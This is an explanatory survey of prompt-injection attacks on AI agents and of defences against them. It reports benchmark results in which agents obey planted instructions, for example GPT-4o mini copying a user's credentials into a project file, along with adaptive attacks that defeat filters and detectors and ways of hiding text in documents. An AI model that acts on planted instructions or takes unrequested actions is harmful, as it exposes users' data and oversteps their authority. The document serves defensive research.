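*INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026 by a team at Vanderbilt University, measures how often agents act on planted instructions. Each agent works in an isolated computer environment and can run one command at a time. It receives one of 40 ordinary tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing documentation. The team hides an instruction in material the agent is likely to read.

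There are 56 such instructions, which fall into five groups: stealing data, altering data, giving someone extra access, disabling safeguards, and installing untrustworthy software. The team collected 41,824 attack trajectories, or records of an agent's steps during an attack, including 26,220 from agents with no added defence.

GPT-4o mini read each trajectory and judged whether the planted instruction had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. An automatic check also looked for traces of an attack, such as a stolen file or a changed password. The table gives the results for agents without added defences.

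| Model | Attacked runs | Success according to the judge | Success according to the automatic check | Open refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 599 | 41.9% | 36.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,832 | 33.8% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,962 | 29.9% | 16.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1,599 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1,691 | 25.7% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 799 | 23.2% | 18.5% | 0.6% |
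| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,850 | 22.0% | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,960 | 20.9% | 14.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 94 | 20.2% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,977 | 18.7% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 519 | 18.5% | 9.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 706 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,599 | 16.8% | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,622 | 13.8% | 9.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,599 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
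| Qwen 3 4B | 814 | 10.4% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1,599 | 8.4% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,800 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,599 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 1.0% |

The team warns against treating Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the safest model on the basis of its score. A spending limit cut its runs short, so it often had less chance to act on an instruction.

In a sample that people checked, the judge also missed 24 of the 60 attacks with which they thought the agent had complied. The sample contained extra cases on which AI judges disagreed, so the error rate across the whole benchmark may be lower.

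The team concludes that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust. The clearest example is GPT-5, which completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, yet attacks succeeded against it about three times as often as against the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in the task and did what both the attacker and the user wanted, like the travel planner described by Cui and colleagues. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have no reason to suspect an attack.

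Weak models weren't reliably safe either. When not under attack, Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of its tasks, yet attacks on it had the third-highest success rate. Across 16 of the models, scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of −0.28 with attack success, which is too weak to establish a trend in such a small group.

### Where the planted instructions worked

The team planted instructions in five attack surfaces: file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and the text that programs print on the screen. The software records where each agent encountered an instruction, but the published tables break down success by task, not by surface.

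Success rates varied widely between tasks, with attacks succeeding 51.6% of the time when the agent was writing technical documentation, 49.9% when it was organising files and 4.6% when it was processing images. The documentation task is the closest to ordinary office work. The most vulnerable tasks required the agent to explore its surroundings and read what it found, but the team didn't compare them systematically with safer tasks, so this exploration may not be the cause.

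Agents were no more resistant to attack when doing security work. In one task, the user asked the agent to find and remove unsafe cryptography, and attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time. GPT-4o mini came across a false notice about a compulsory audit, copied the user's login credentials into a project file and then resumed the task.

The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. The team took attacks that had worked in its own set-up and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Only 102 of 456 attempts, or 22%, worked again. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because the team selected only attacks that had succeeded before. The main results therefore can't be used to predict how often an attack would work on a particular product, especially an email assistant, which has different tools and tasks.

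### Refusals and defences in INFUSE

The models rarely refused openly, so users seldom get a warning that someone has tampered with their files. The lack of open refusals doesn't mean the models usually obeyed, because an agent can ignore an instruction without mentioning it.

Refusals often had other causes, and they usually left the user's task unfinished. The team looked at 100 refusals from an earlier version of the data, and in 98 of them the agent had failed to complete the task. Some agents had stopped because they believed a planted message saying the work could not continue, which may have been what the attacker wanted. The team found 14 runs in which the agent clearly recognised the attack, 13 of them by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the agent didn't complete the task in any of them.

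To test defences, the team chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, attacks on the five models in this test succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with an average of 19.6% for the full benchmark.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Repeated reminders to follow only the user's instructions | 14.3% |
| Labels around outside text, with a warning not to obey it | 25.7% |
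| Rewriting outside text in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a separate safety model | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a separate safety model | 44.0% |

The reminders worked best, but their effect on the user's task varied. They raised the completion rate by 42.4 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and lowered it by 16.9 on Gemma 3 12B. Rewriting the text made attacks slightly more successful on two of the five models. The comparison isn't exact, because the team tested the first three defences on fewer tasks for most models.

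In a separate test, Meta-SecAlign's training reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Two designs that limit what an agent can do made no measurable improvement, but the team had to adapt both to its command-line set-up.

The planted instructions were fixed and hand-written. An attacker who knew the wording of the reminders could try to write instructions that bypass them, much as Måløy found a new version of his attack within days of Microsoft's first fix.

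## How a document attack differs from a user's prompt as a threat

Someone who plants an instruction in a file is in a very different position from someone who types it into a chat window, even when the wording is identical. A comparison of the attackers in Yi Liu's and Yupei Liu's studies shows the difference.

| | Instruction typed by a user | Instruction in a document |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The person using the application | Someone who wrote or altered the document |
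| Who suffers | Usually the provider | Usually the user, sometimes outsiders such as rival applicants |
| Access to the application | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Knowledge of the request | The attacker writes it | The attacker has to guess it |
| Chance to try again | Many attempts, with replies to learn from | Often one attempt and no reply |
| Visibility | The provider can read the text if it keeps logs | The user may or may not be able to see the text |
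| Victims per attempt | Usually one application | One reader or many |
| Authority of the text | Some, within the developer's limits | None, unless the user or developer grants it |

### Attackers, victims and second attempts

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the user is the attacker in direct injection but can be an unknowing victim of indirect injection. The two Liu studies fit this pattern, since the attack harms the provider in one and the hiring manager in the other. One exception is a user who tricks a badly designed chatbot into opening its database, which harms everyone whose details are in it.

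A user can also use the application's replies to revise a failed attack, as in the HouYi method of Yi Liu and colleagues. An attacker who hides instructions in a document, like the job applicant described by Yupei Liu and colleagues, may get one attempt and no reply.

The difference matters because an attacker needs only one success. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

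1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ,

which is 5% for one attempt and about 64% for 20. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from replies should do better than this, and one who keeps sending the same failed text may do worse.

Some document attackers can also test their attacks in advance. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) assumes an indirect attacker who can refine the injected text by trial and error and who knows the system prompt and the model's parameters. Few real attackers know that much, but trial and error is realistic when the target is a product anyone can buy. An attacker can test an email on their own copy of an office assistant before sending it.

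An attacker who cannot retry with a document can also compensate by reaching more people. Yupei Liu and colleagues mention an attacker who adds instructions to a web page to mislead translation or search tools. If 20 people's assistants read the page, the same calculation gives a 64% chance that at least one obeys. A résumé usually reaches one employer at a time. A typed prompt usually affects one conversation, unless the application publishes its replies, as the hijacked Twitter bot did in 2022.

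A document's author doesn't choose the user's request. Zhu and colleagues consider direct injection less relevant to peer review because a paper's author can't control what the reviewer types. But the author can safely guess that the reviewer will ask for some kind of assessment. Someone who plants text on a public web page can predict much less about the request.

### Visibility and authority

An injection doesn't have to be hidden, although hidden text has attracted most of the press coverage. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) examined six published attacks on real systems. The user could have seen the injected text in five of them, though in one of those five it was encoded and a reader might not have understood it. The researchers chose the six attacks for their variety, so the sample doesn't show how common visible injections are.

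Whether text is hidden also depends on how someone views the document. A comment in a web page's code doesn't appear in a browser, but anyone who opens the code can read it.

Developers try to teach models to give a user's typed text more authority than documents. OpenAI says it trains its models to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user and tool, where "tool" covers whatever a program or search returns. Its first Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, required them to treat instructions in file attachments as information by default, according to the passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly but should take into account that the email contains them.

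These documents describe how the developers want models to behave, but the successful attacks on email and coding agents show that models don't always do so.

A user's authority also has limits. If a message in the user's turn is presented as coming from the business that deployed Claude, Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of giving it more than a user's level of trust unless something verifies it. Claude can still follow an unverified instruction to be more cautious, such as not swearing, because it would do that for any user, so the claim of authority matters only when the request goes beyond what a user may ask.

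### The same sentence in two places

Suppose a buyer asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's contract and adds, "Keep it to one sentence." The buyer is entitled to decide the summary's length, so the assistant should do as asked.

Suppose the buyer asks only for a summary, and the supplier has put "Keep it to one sentence" on the first line of the contract. If the assistant obeys, the supplier has decided how much the buyer learns. A one-sentence summary could easily leave out a price rise on page nine. The supplier had no right to set the summary's length, even if the contract is fair and the summary turns out well.

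The model may have no way to tell these situations apart. If *s* is the request for a summary, *i* the extra sentence and *x* the rest of the contract, then

(*s* ⊕ *i*) ⊕ *x* = *s* ⊕ (*i* ⊕ *x*).

The buyer typed the sentence *i* in the case on the left, and the supplier wrote it in the case on the right. An application that simply joins the texts sends the model the same string in both cases, with no record of who wrote *i*.

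An instruction isn't always legitimate just because the user typed it. If a lender's developer has instructed an assistant to list every fee, a customer who asks for a one-sentence answer is asking for something the developer has ruled out. A user can also give authority to instructions in a document. Chang and colleagues use the example of a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. That instruction is part of the content if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asks an agent to carry out the document's instructions.

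Deleting every instruction from the contract could remove information the buyer needs. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that a model shouldn't obey instructions in data but also shouldn't suppress them when the task requires them. If the buyer asks what the contract tells its readers to do, the answer should include the supplier's sentence.

### A stranger's file

A user who uploads a stranger's file has chosen to share it but didn't write it and may not have read it. For such files, one defence in *Hidden in Memory* (2026) allows only the user's own typed request to authorise tool use and treats instructions in uploaded content as data to analyse.

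The distinction between a user's prompt and a document is harder to apply when the user pastes the document into the prompt. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes instructors who put unusual instructions in white text in an assignment to catch students who use language models. A student who pastes the assignment into a chatbot unknowingly includes those instructions in their own message, so an application that trusts everything in the user's message will trust the instructor's text too.

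The rule would also be too strict if it applied to every file, because programmers give coding agents instruction files that the agents are supposed to follow. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that these files mix rules with descriptions. An agent should obey a rule to run the tests before saving a change, but it should check a description of the code against the code itself, since the description may be out of date.

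When a user asks a model to follow a file, that permission covers only what the user could reasonably have meant. In one attack that Chang and colleagues examined, a user asked Claude to follow the set-up instructions in a PDF, where the attacker had included a destructive command. Claude rejected the command when it appeared openly, but a version disguised as one of the set-up steps succeeded. The user's request for help with set-up didn't extend to that command.

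### An applicant's own document

An applicant who uploads a résumé is still an outside party, because the employer uses the screening tool. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) likewise treats a grant applicant's submission as third-party content that an adversary may control.

The roles are less clear if the employer's website also has a chatbot for applicants. An applicant who asks the chatbot about working hours is its user, and an attempt to extract its confidential prompt would be direct injection. If the same chatbot also scores the applicant's résumé for the employer, the applicant is both a user and an outside party. Whether an attack is direct or indirect then matters less than what the applicant is allowed to request. Applicants may ask about the job, but they aren't allowed to set their own score, whether they type the request into the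 chat or put it in the résumé.

### Forms and exams

Some documents contain visible instructions for an honest purpose. A tax form tells people which boxes to complete, and an exam paper tells candidates to answer three questions out of five. These instructions are for the person filling in the form or sitting the exam, so an assistant asked only to summarise the document should report them. If a user asks for help completing the form, the assistant should generally follow its instructions, because the request depends on them.

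A document can't gain authority over an assistant by claiming it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern that task. For instance, a developer may require an assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker, but the assistant need not obey a document merely because its text describes a decision as authoritative. By the same reasoning, a form can specify which boxes an assistant should complete, but the user must decide separately whether to provide their email password if a box requests it.

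### The quiz with a sixth problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, November 2026) describes an experiment that tested this boundary with two PDFs of an algebra quiz. They looked the same on the page, each with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second PDF also had extra material in its text layer, including an ordinary sixth problem with a quadratic equation to solve.

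The experimenters gave each PDF to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, in a fresh session. They asked for a complete worked answer sheet, including the optional challenge, and didn't mention hidden text. With the first PDF, both assistants answered the five problems and the challenge. With the second, both also solved the sixth problem correctly.

Claude and Codex both noticed something unusual. Claude wrote on its answer sheet that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes directed at AI as document content rather than instructions, but it answered the problem anyway.

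The text layer also contained requests for the model's provider and version, a cryptographic signature and a phrase from *The Shining*. Neither assistant's answer sheet included any of these. The text layer listed two of the visible problems in the wrong order, but both assistants followed the order on the page.

Howard argues that the user authorised an answer sheet for the quiz, and that this didn't make every piece of extractable text an instruction. On that view, whoever added the sixth problem expanded the assistants' task without permission. This is prompt injection in the broad sense but not by Yupei Liu's stricter definition, because the assistants still did everything the user asked.

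The assistants' behaviour also has an innocent explanation. The user asked for complete answers to a quiz, and the extra item looked like one of its questions. A teacher might well want to know that a problem was missing from the printed page. Claude's note gave the user a chance to spot the discrepancy, although someone who copied only the answers would have missed it.

Howard reports one run per assistant with each PDF and had no control over how either assistant processed the files. The experiment shows that assistants can act on a hidden request, but not how often they do. The results suggest that invisibility alone didn't determine what the assistants did, because all the added requests were invisible and the assistants acted only on the one that looked like part of the user's task.

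### Provenance and authority as a dividing line

Provenance and authority distinguish a user's prompt from a document attack better than whether the text is hidden. Provenance means who wrote the text and how it reached the model. Authority means whether the writer has the right to direct the model on the matter in question.

In the quiz example, the sixth problem is invisible no matter who wrote it. Answering it would be helpful if the teacher had written it and a formatting error had hidden it, but it would be unauthorised work if an outsider had added it.

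Hidden text also serves very different purposes. *PhantomLint* (2025) found hidden prompts in theses, a book chapter, blog posts and personal homepages, as well as in CVs and preprints. One prompt, in a thesis, appeared intended to ruin any AI summary. One paper contained a hidden request for a particular phrase, meant to reveal whether a reviewer had used a language model. Concealment can still be evidence of intent, as it was for the judge in Connecticut, but it doesn't identify the author or the purpose.

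The conference traps are a harder case. Sören Auer, whose experience The Transmitter reported, stopped blaming a NeurIPS paper's authors for its hidden text once he suspected the organisers had added it. Organisers have some authority here because they may set rules for reviewers, and the reviewers Agarwal and colleagues caught at ICML had agreed not to use language models. That agreement can justify the trap, but the hidden instruction is still indirect prompt injection, because the organisers aren't users of the reviewer's chatbot.

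Provenance is also hard to establish. In another attack that Chang and colleagues examined, someone added invisible instructions to a legitimate set of security guidelines that a user had installed for Claude. The user trusted the guidelines, but the attacker's lines arrived in the same file, so a label marking the whole file as trusted would be wrong about those lines. An agent with long-term memory has a similar problem if it saves a rule from a hostile document, because the rule may look like guidance from the user in a later session.

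## Warnings, filters and document checks as defences

An application often can't tell who wrote a line of text, so the simplest defences don't depend on knowing. They warn the model about instructions in the data, change the data before the model receives it, or look for signs of an attack and block the document. A developer can add any of these to an existing application without retraining its model. Yupei Liu and colleagues tested ten such defences in their benchmark, five meant to make an injected instruction fail and five meant to detect it.

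### Five preventive defences on GPT-4

Delimiters, sandwich prevention and instructional prevention add text around the data. Delimiters, which in this test are three single quotation marks, show the model where the data starts and stops. Sandwich prevention repeats the user's task after the data, so that the attacker's instruction no longer comes right before the reply. Instructional prevention adds text to the instruction prompt warning the model that malicious users may try to change the task and telling it to carry on regardless.

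Paraphrasing and retokenization change the data itself. In paraphrasing, the model first rewords the data, which should break up the attacker's sequence of a false reply, an instruction and injected data. Retokenization splits rarer words into smaller tokens than usual, so the model receives the attack as an unfamiliar series of tokens.

The table shows how well the combined attack did against each defence on GPT-4, averaged over the seven target tasks. The last column shows how much each defence changed GPT-4's score on the user's task when there was no attack.

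| Defence | Mean ASV | Range of ASV across target tasks | Average change with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.73 to 0.76 | n/a |
| Paraphrasing | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.46 | −0.14 |
| Instructional prevention | 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.73 | −0.003 |
| Retokenization | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.58 | −0.06 |
| Sandwich prevention | 0.46 | 0.26 to 0.70 | −0.01 |
| Delimiters | 0.48 | 0.29 to 0.72 | −0.08 |

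These averages come from the paper's per-task scores. The paper gives −0.06 for sandwich prevention and −0.02 for instructional prevention, which are totals over the seven tasks.

Paraphrasing weakened the attack most, but it also did the most damage to performance on the user's tasks. It cut GPT-4's score on grammar correction from 0.48 to 0.01, probably because a reworded sentence no longer contains the mistakes the user wanted corrected. GPT-4's score on detecting hateful messages fell from 0.79 to 0.50. Delimiters also reduced the grammar correction score to zero, though they slightly improved the average over the five classification tasks.

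Instructional prevention offered the best trade-off, halving the attack success value (ASV) with almost no average loss of performance. But it had nearly no effect when the user wanted a summary, lowering the ASV only from 0.75 to 0.73. All five defences also made GPT-4's summaries worse, with scores falling from 0.38 to between 0.22 and 0.24. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 treated the added warnings as part of the text and summarised them too. Summarising is one of the most common tasks people give an assistant with a document, and the averages overstate how well these defences work for it.

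### Five detectors on GPT-4

Two of the detectors measure perplexity, one over the whole text and the other over each short stretch of it. Liu and colleagues set their thresholds so that each would flag at most 1% of a sample of clean texts. Another detector prompts the model to say whether it would allow the text to go to a chatbot. Response-based detection checks whether the reply is a valid answer to the user's task, so it would flag a summary returned by a spam filter.

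Known-answer detection tests whether suspect data can override an instruction to the model. The application tells the model to repeat a secret string of seven random characters and ignore the text that follows, then adds the data. If the reply doesn't contain the secret, something in the data has probably overridden the instruction, so the application flags the data.

| Detector | Combined attacks missed, by target task | Clean texts wrongly flagged, by target task |
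|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 77% to 100% | 0% to 3% |
| Perplexity of each stretch | 40% to 99% | 0% to 4% |
| Asking the model | 0% | 15% to 93% |
| Response-based | 15% to 100% | 0% to 13% |
| Known-answer | 0% to 12% | 0% to 7% |

Asking GPT-4 whether to pass on each text caught every attack, but also flagged 93% of the clean texts in hate detection and 83% in spam detection. Liu and colleagues suspect that training had made GPT-4 too cautious. The question may also have caused false alarms, because a model could refuse to pass on a hateful message without believing that it contains an injection.

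Response-based detection missed every attack on summarisation and grammar correction, where almost any text could be a valid reply. It would also miss the applicant who adds "Print yes" to a résumé, because "yes" is one of the two answers the hiring manager asked for.

Known-answer detection did best against the combined attack, but it missed up to 86% of fake-completion attacks and 77% of context-ignoring ones when the injected task was sentiment analysis. Most of the attacks that often got past it also hijacked the model. A developer who chose a detector by its results on the strongest attack would therefore have been poorly protected against weaker ones.

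Even a perfect detector doesn't complete the user's task. If the software blocks a doctored résumé, the hiring manager still doesn't know whether the applicant has three years of experience. Liu and colleagues noted that researchers lacked ways to recover the clean text after detecting an attack.

### Newer detectors

Later detectors include Meta's PromptGuard, a small classifier trained on a large collection of attacks. DataSentinel is a version of known-answer detection that trains the model further to make it more sensitive to injected instructions. Attention Tracker measures attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the prompt, and looks for a shift from the user's instruction to something in the data.

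Jia and colleagues tested PromptGuard and Attention Tracker against the combined attack on the seven tasks from Yupei Liu's benchmark and on a set of multiple-choice questions. PromptGuard caught every attack but also flagged 89% of the clean texts in the benchmark and 84% in the multiple-choice set. Attention Tracker raised no false alarms and caught every attack in the benchmark, but it missed 69% of the attacks in the multiple-choice set.

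Attention Tracker nevertheless had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on both sets. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen clean text. A perfect AUC means that some threshold would separate all the attacks from all the clean texts. But the developer has to set the threshold in advance, and one that suits short messages may be wrong for exam questions. Jia and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should report misses and false alarms as well as AUC.

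General-purpose detectors did badly on real résumés. Zhang and colleagues made a test set of 10,000 résumés from the hireEZ collection, 100 of which contained hidden text. DataSentinel flagged 87 of the 100, but only 0.9% of its alarms were correct, slightly below the 1% expected from flagging résumés at random. PromptGuard found five of the 100, and PromptArmor, which uses a reasoning model to look for injections, found seven. About half of their alarms were correct.

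PromptGuard flagged most clean texts in one of these studies and almost none in the other, so its error rate in one setting is a poor predictor of its error rate in another. The two teams may also have used different versions of it.

Zhang and colleagues say the detectors missed résumés because the hidden text rarely contained explicit instructions. Under the narrow definition of prompt injection, a hidden list of skills doesn't count, so a detector that doesn't flag one hasn't made an error. The test also can't show how the hireEZ detectors compare, because the team picked the 100 résumés from those that both of its detectors had flagged.

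False alarms are a particular problem with harmless text about security. A security engineer's résumé or a paper about prompt injection could easily trigger one. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that adding difficult harmless examples to a detector's training almost eliminated false alarms on the benchmark's own examples, but many remained on text from outside sources.

Some researchers look for signs of an attack inside the model. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal values of eight open models, recorded just before each reply. The classifiers predicted whether the latest tool output contained an injection, with an AUC between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, tasks and system prompts not in their training data.

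The models often followed the injected instructions anyway. In difficult tests, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.2% of the time. Dong and colleagues reduced this to 2.9% by using the classifier to decide when to insert a short piece of reasoning about injection. On Qwen3.5-27B, the same method reduced the rate from 34.6% to zero.

These results are promising, but the objection to relying on AUC also applies to them. Dong and colleagues also reported each model's score from the layer that did best on the test data, so a developer should expect somewhat lower scores. The classifier needs access to a model's internal values, although one built on Qwen3-8B also worked on records of other models' behaviour.

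### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Most of the results so far come from fixed sets of attacks, but an attacker can change an attempt that fails. In an adaptive attack, the tester adjusts the injected text to the defence in the same way.

When Jia and colleagues optimised text to evade Attention Tracker, the detector missed between 66% and 96% of attacks on the benchmark, depending on how much of the text they allowed to change, and all of the attacks on the multiple-choice set. Every attack that evaded detection also made the model follow the injected instructions. The samples were small, with 50 and 25 cases, and the method required access to the model's parameters.

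Dong and colleagues also ran two adaptive tests, and their classifiers still had AUCs between 0.96 and 1.00, but both tests were less demanding than the test of Attention Tracker. In one, they kept rewritten injections that hijacked the agent, rather than ones that fooled the classifier. In the other, they only added a sentence telling the model not to represent the attack internally.

The broadest adaptive study is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

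Two of the 12 defences resemble ones from Yupei Liu's benchmark. One repeats the user's prompt after the data, and the other, called spotlighting, separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters (PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. DataSentinel failed in every case tested.

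Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office text, such as a note about company policy, and didn't openly contradict the user. Nasr and colleagues point out that a filter can't catch such text without also flagging much more of the genuine material. This is the kind of injection that worked on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants beat every challenge, while the automated search beat 69% of a selected group of them.

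Individual attempts usually failed, though. In the challenge protected by PromptGuard, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. On five of the six model settings, the success rate was higher with PromptGuard than without it. The submissions in the two challenges were different, so this doesn't show that the filter helped attackers, but it also gives no evidence that the filter hindered them.

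These attackers had advantages that few real ones have, including ample computing power and, in the automated tests of filters, the detector's own confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place and learns only whether each injection succeeded. A language model revised each injection over six rounds. The table shows the attacks' success rates against three filters protecting an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini.

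| Filter | Fixed attack | After six rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

These rates are far below those reported by Nasr and colleagues, so a filter's apparent strength depends heavily on the attacker the testers assume. It also depends on the model behind the filter. PIGuard let through only 4.6% of the revised attacks when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a low rate on that model would not show that a filter works.

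The filters also removed harmless content that the agent needed. As a result, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

How the user words a request also affects the risk. PIGuard let through 17.3% of revised attacks on GPT-4o-mini when the user specified the whole task, but 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The attacker can then write the injection as another item on the list. Several defences that restrict an agent's actions performed better.

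Fixed tests have some value for documents, because a filter trained on well-known wording might stop an applicant who copies a line from social media. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks. The adaptive results are a better guide to how well a defence works against an attacker who can rehearse on their own copy of a product.

### Comparing the page with the text layer

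A file has both a visible page and a text layer, so software can compare them. A typed prompt offers no such comparison. PhantomLint, a tool built by Toby Murray at the University of Melbourne, makes this check in four steps:

1. It extracts the text of the document in blocks and looks for passages similar to a short list of known injection phrases.
2. It makes an image of the part of the page where each suspicious block should appear.
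3. It runs character-recognition software on that image to find out what a reader can see.
4. It raises an alarm if suspicious words occur in the extracted text but not in the image.

This works however the author hid the text, because the tool looks for the result of hiding it rather than a particular trick. *PhantomLint* reports that the tool detected the hidden prompt in all 26 documents made for the test, which covered nine ways of hiding text, and in all 113 real documents collected from the web. On the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, it raised three alarms, all false, for a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. The causes were letters from non-English alphabets and a passage in very small print that the recognition software misread.

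The tool's perfect detection rate is less impressive because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for well-known injection phrases, several of which resemble those on PhantomLint's list. An injection in unusual words could get past the first step, and so would the hidden skills that make up most of the hireEZ cases. The tool also found no real hidden prompts in the ICML papers, although the organisers had reported a handful among the accepted ones. The authors may have deleted them from the final versions, or the tool may have missed them.

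PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, one such laptop would need about 19 days to check the 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026, though a conference could easily use more computers. The main hireEZ detector takes 1.35 seconds per résumé. The second takes about 25 seconds and sometimes reports visible text as hidden.

Many applications convert a PDF to plain text before running a filter, and the conversion removes the evidence that a line was invisible. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested detectors on computer-generated one-page PDFs from a collection of 29,322, a third of which contained hidden instructions. A detector that used both the file's structure and its text correctly classified 95.9% of a set of 973 injected files and 973 harmless counterparts. PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, missed most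 of the injections.

Another text-only detector got a perfect score, but further checks showed that it relied on accidental clues from how the researchers had made the files. The researchers don't claim that their own detector would work as well on real documents or on unfamiliar ways of hiding text.

Comparing the page with its text layer can't detect a visible instruction. PhantomLint, by design, did not flag six documents that displayed their prompts openly, since otherwise it would flag every article that quotes a prompt. But most of the attacks Chang and colleagues examined were visible. A tool like this could also flag a paper because of hidden text that the conference itself added as a trap.

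An application could also give the model only the text that character-recognition software reads from an image of the page. This would remove most hidden text without anyone having to detect it. But the software can sometimes read text too faint for people to notice, and visible instructions would still reach the model.

### Long documents

A single injected sentence is a tiny part of a manuscript or an email thread. *LongPIBench* tested detectors on long documents in which the injected message was written as if it came from someone in authority. The table gives the results for 100 generated papers and 100 generated résumés.

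| Detector | Papers: clean flagged | Papers: attacks missed | Résumés: clean flagged | Résumés: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 43% | 3% | 35% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Protect AI (DeBERTa) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
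| PIShield | 0% | 34% | 0% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | 4% | 62% | 0% | 42% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 75% | 0% | 41% | 0% |

Five of the nine detectors gave the same verdict on practically every document, so they are useless for this purpose. Known-answer detection flagged almost no clean texts in the 2023 benchmark but flagged every clean one here, probably because thousands of words of ordinary text can distract a model from repeating a secret string just as an injection can.

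PIShield, which reads a model's internal values, had the most usable results. It raised no false alarms on any of the four document types, though it missed 13% of attacks in code reviews and 85% in emails.

Splitting a long document into pieces and checking each one might help a detector notice a short injection, but it also multiplies the chances of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean pieces and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a clean document of 20 pieces is

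1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Preventive defences did no better on long documents. With no defence, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 98% of the time on average across the four document tasks. Warnings left the rate at 98%, while delimiters and repeating the user's task lowered it only to 96%. PromptLocate, which finds and removes the injected passage, lowered it the most, to 45%. It relied on DataSentinel to decide which documents to search, and since DataSentinel flagged every clean paper, PromptLocate would also search clean papers for passages to remove.

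On three benchmarks with shorter inputs, attacks never succeeded against PromptLocate. *LongPIBench* concludes that short tests make defences look much stronger than they are. Length may not explain the whole gap between the short and long tests. The paper says it used the combined attack for this comparison, but its averages for long documents match its results for a different attack, the false message from authority, which was generally more effective.

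### How many alarms are false

Hidden instructions are rare in most document collections, so even a detector with low error rates can produce many false alarms. Suppose an employer checks 200,000 files, 1% of which contain an injection, with a detector that misses 5% of the injected files and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 1,900 injected files and 1,980 clean ones.

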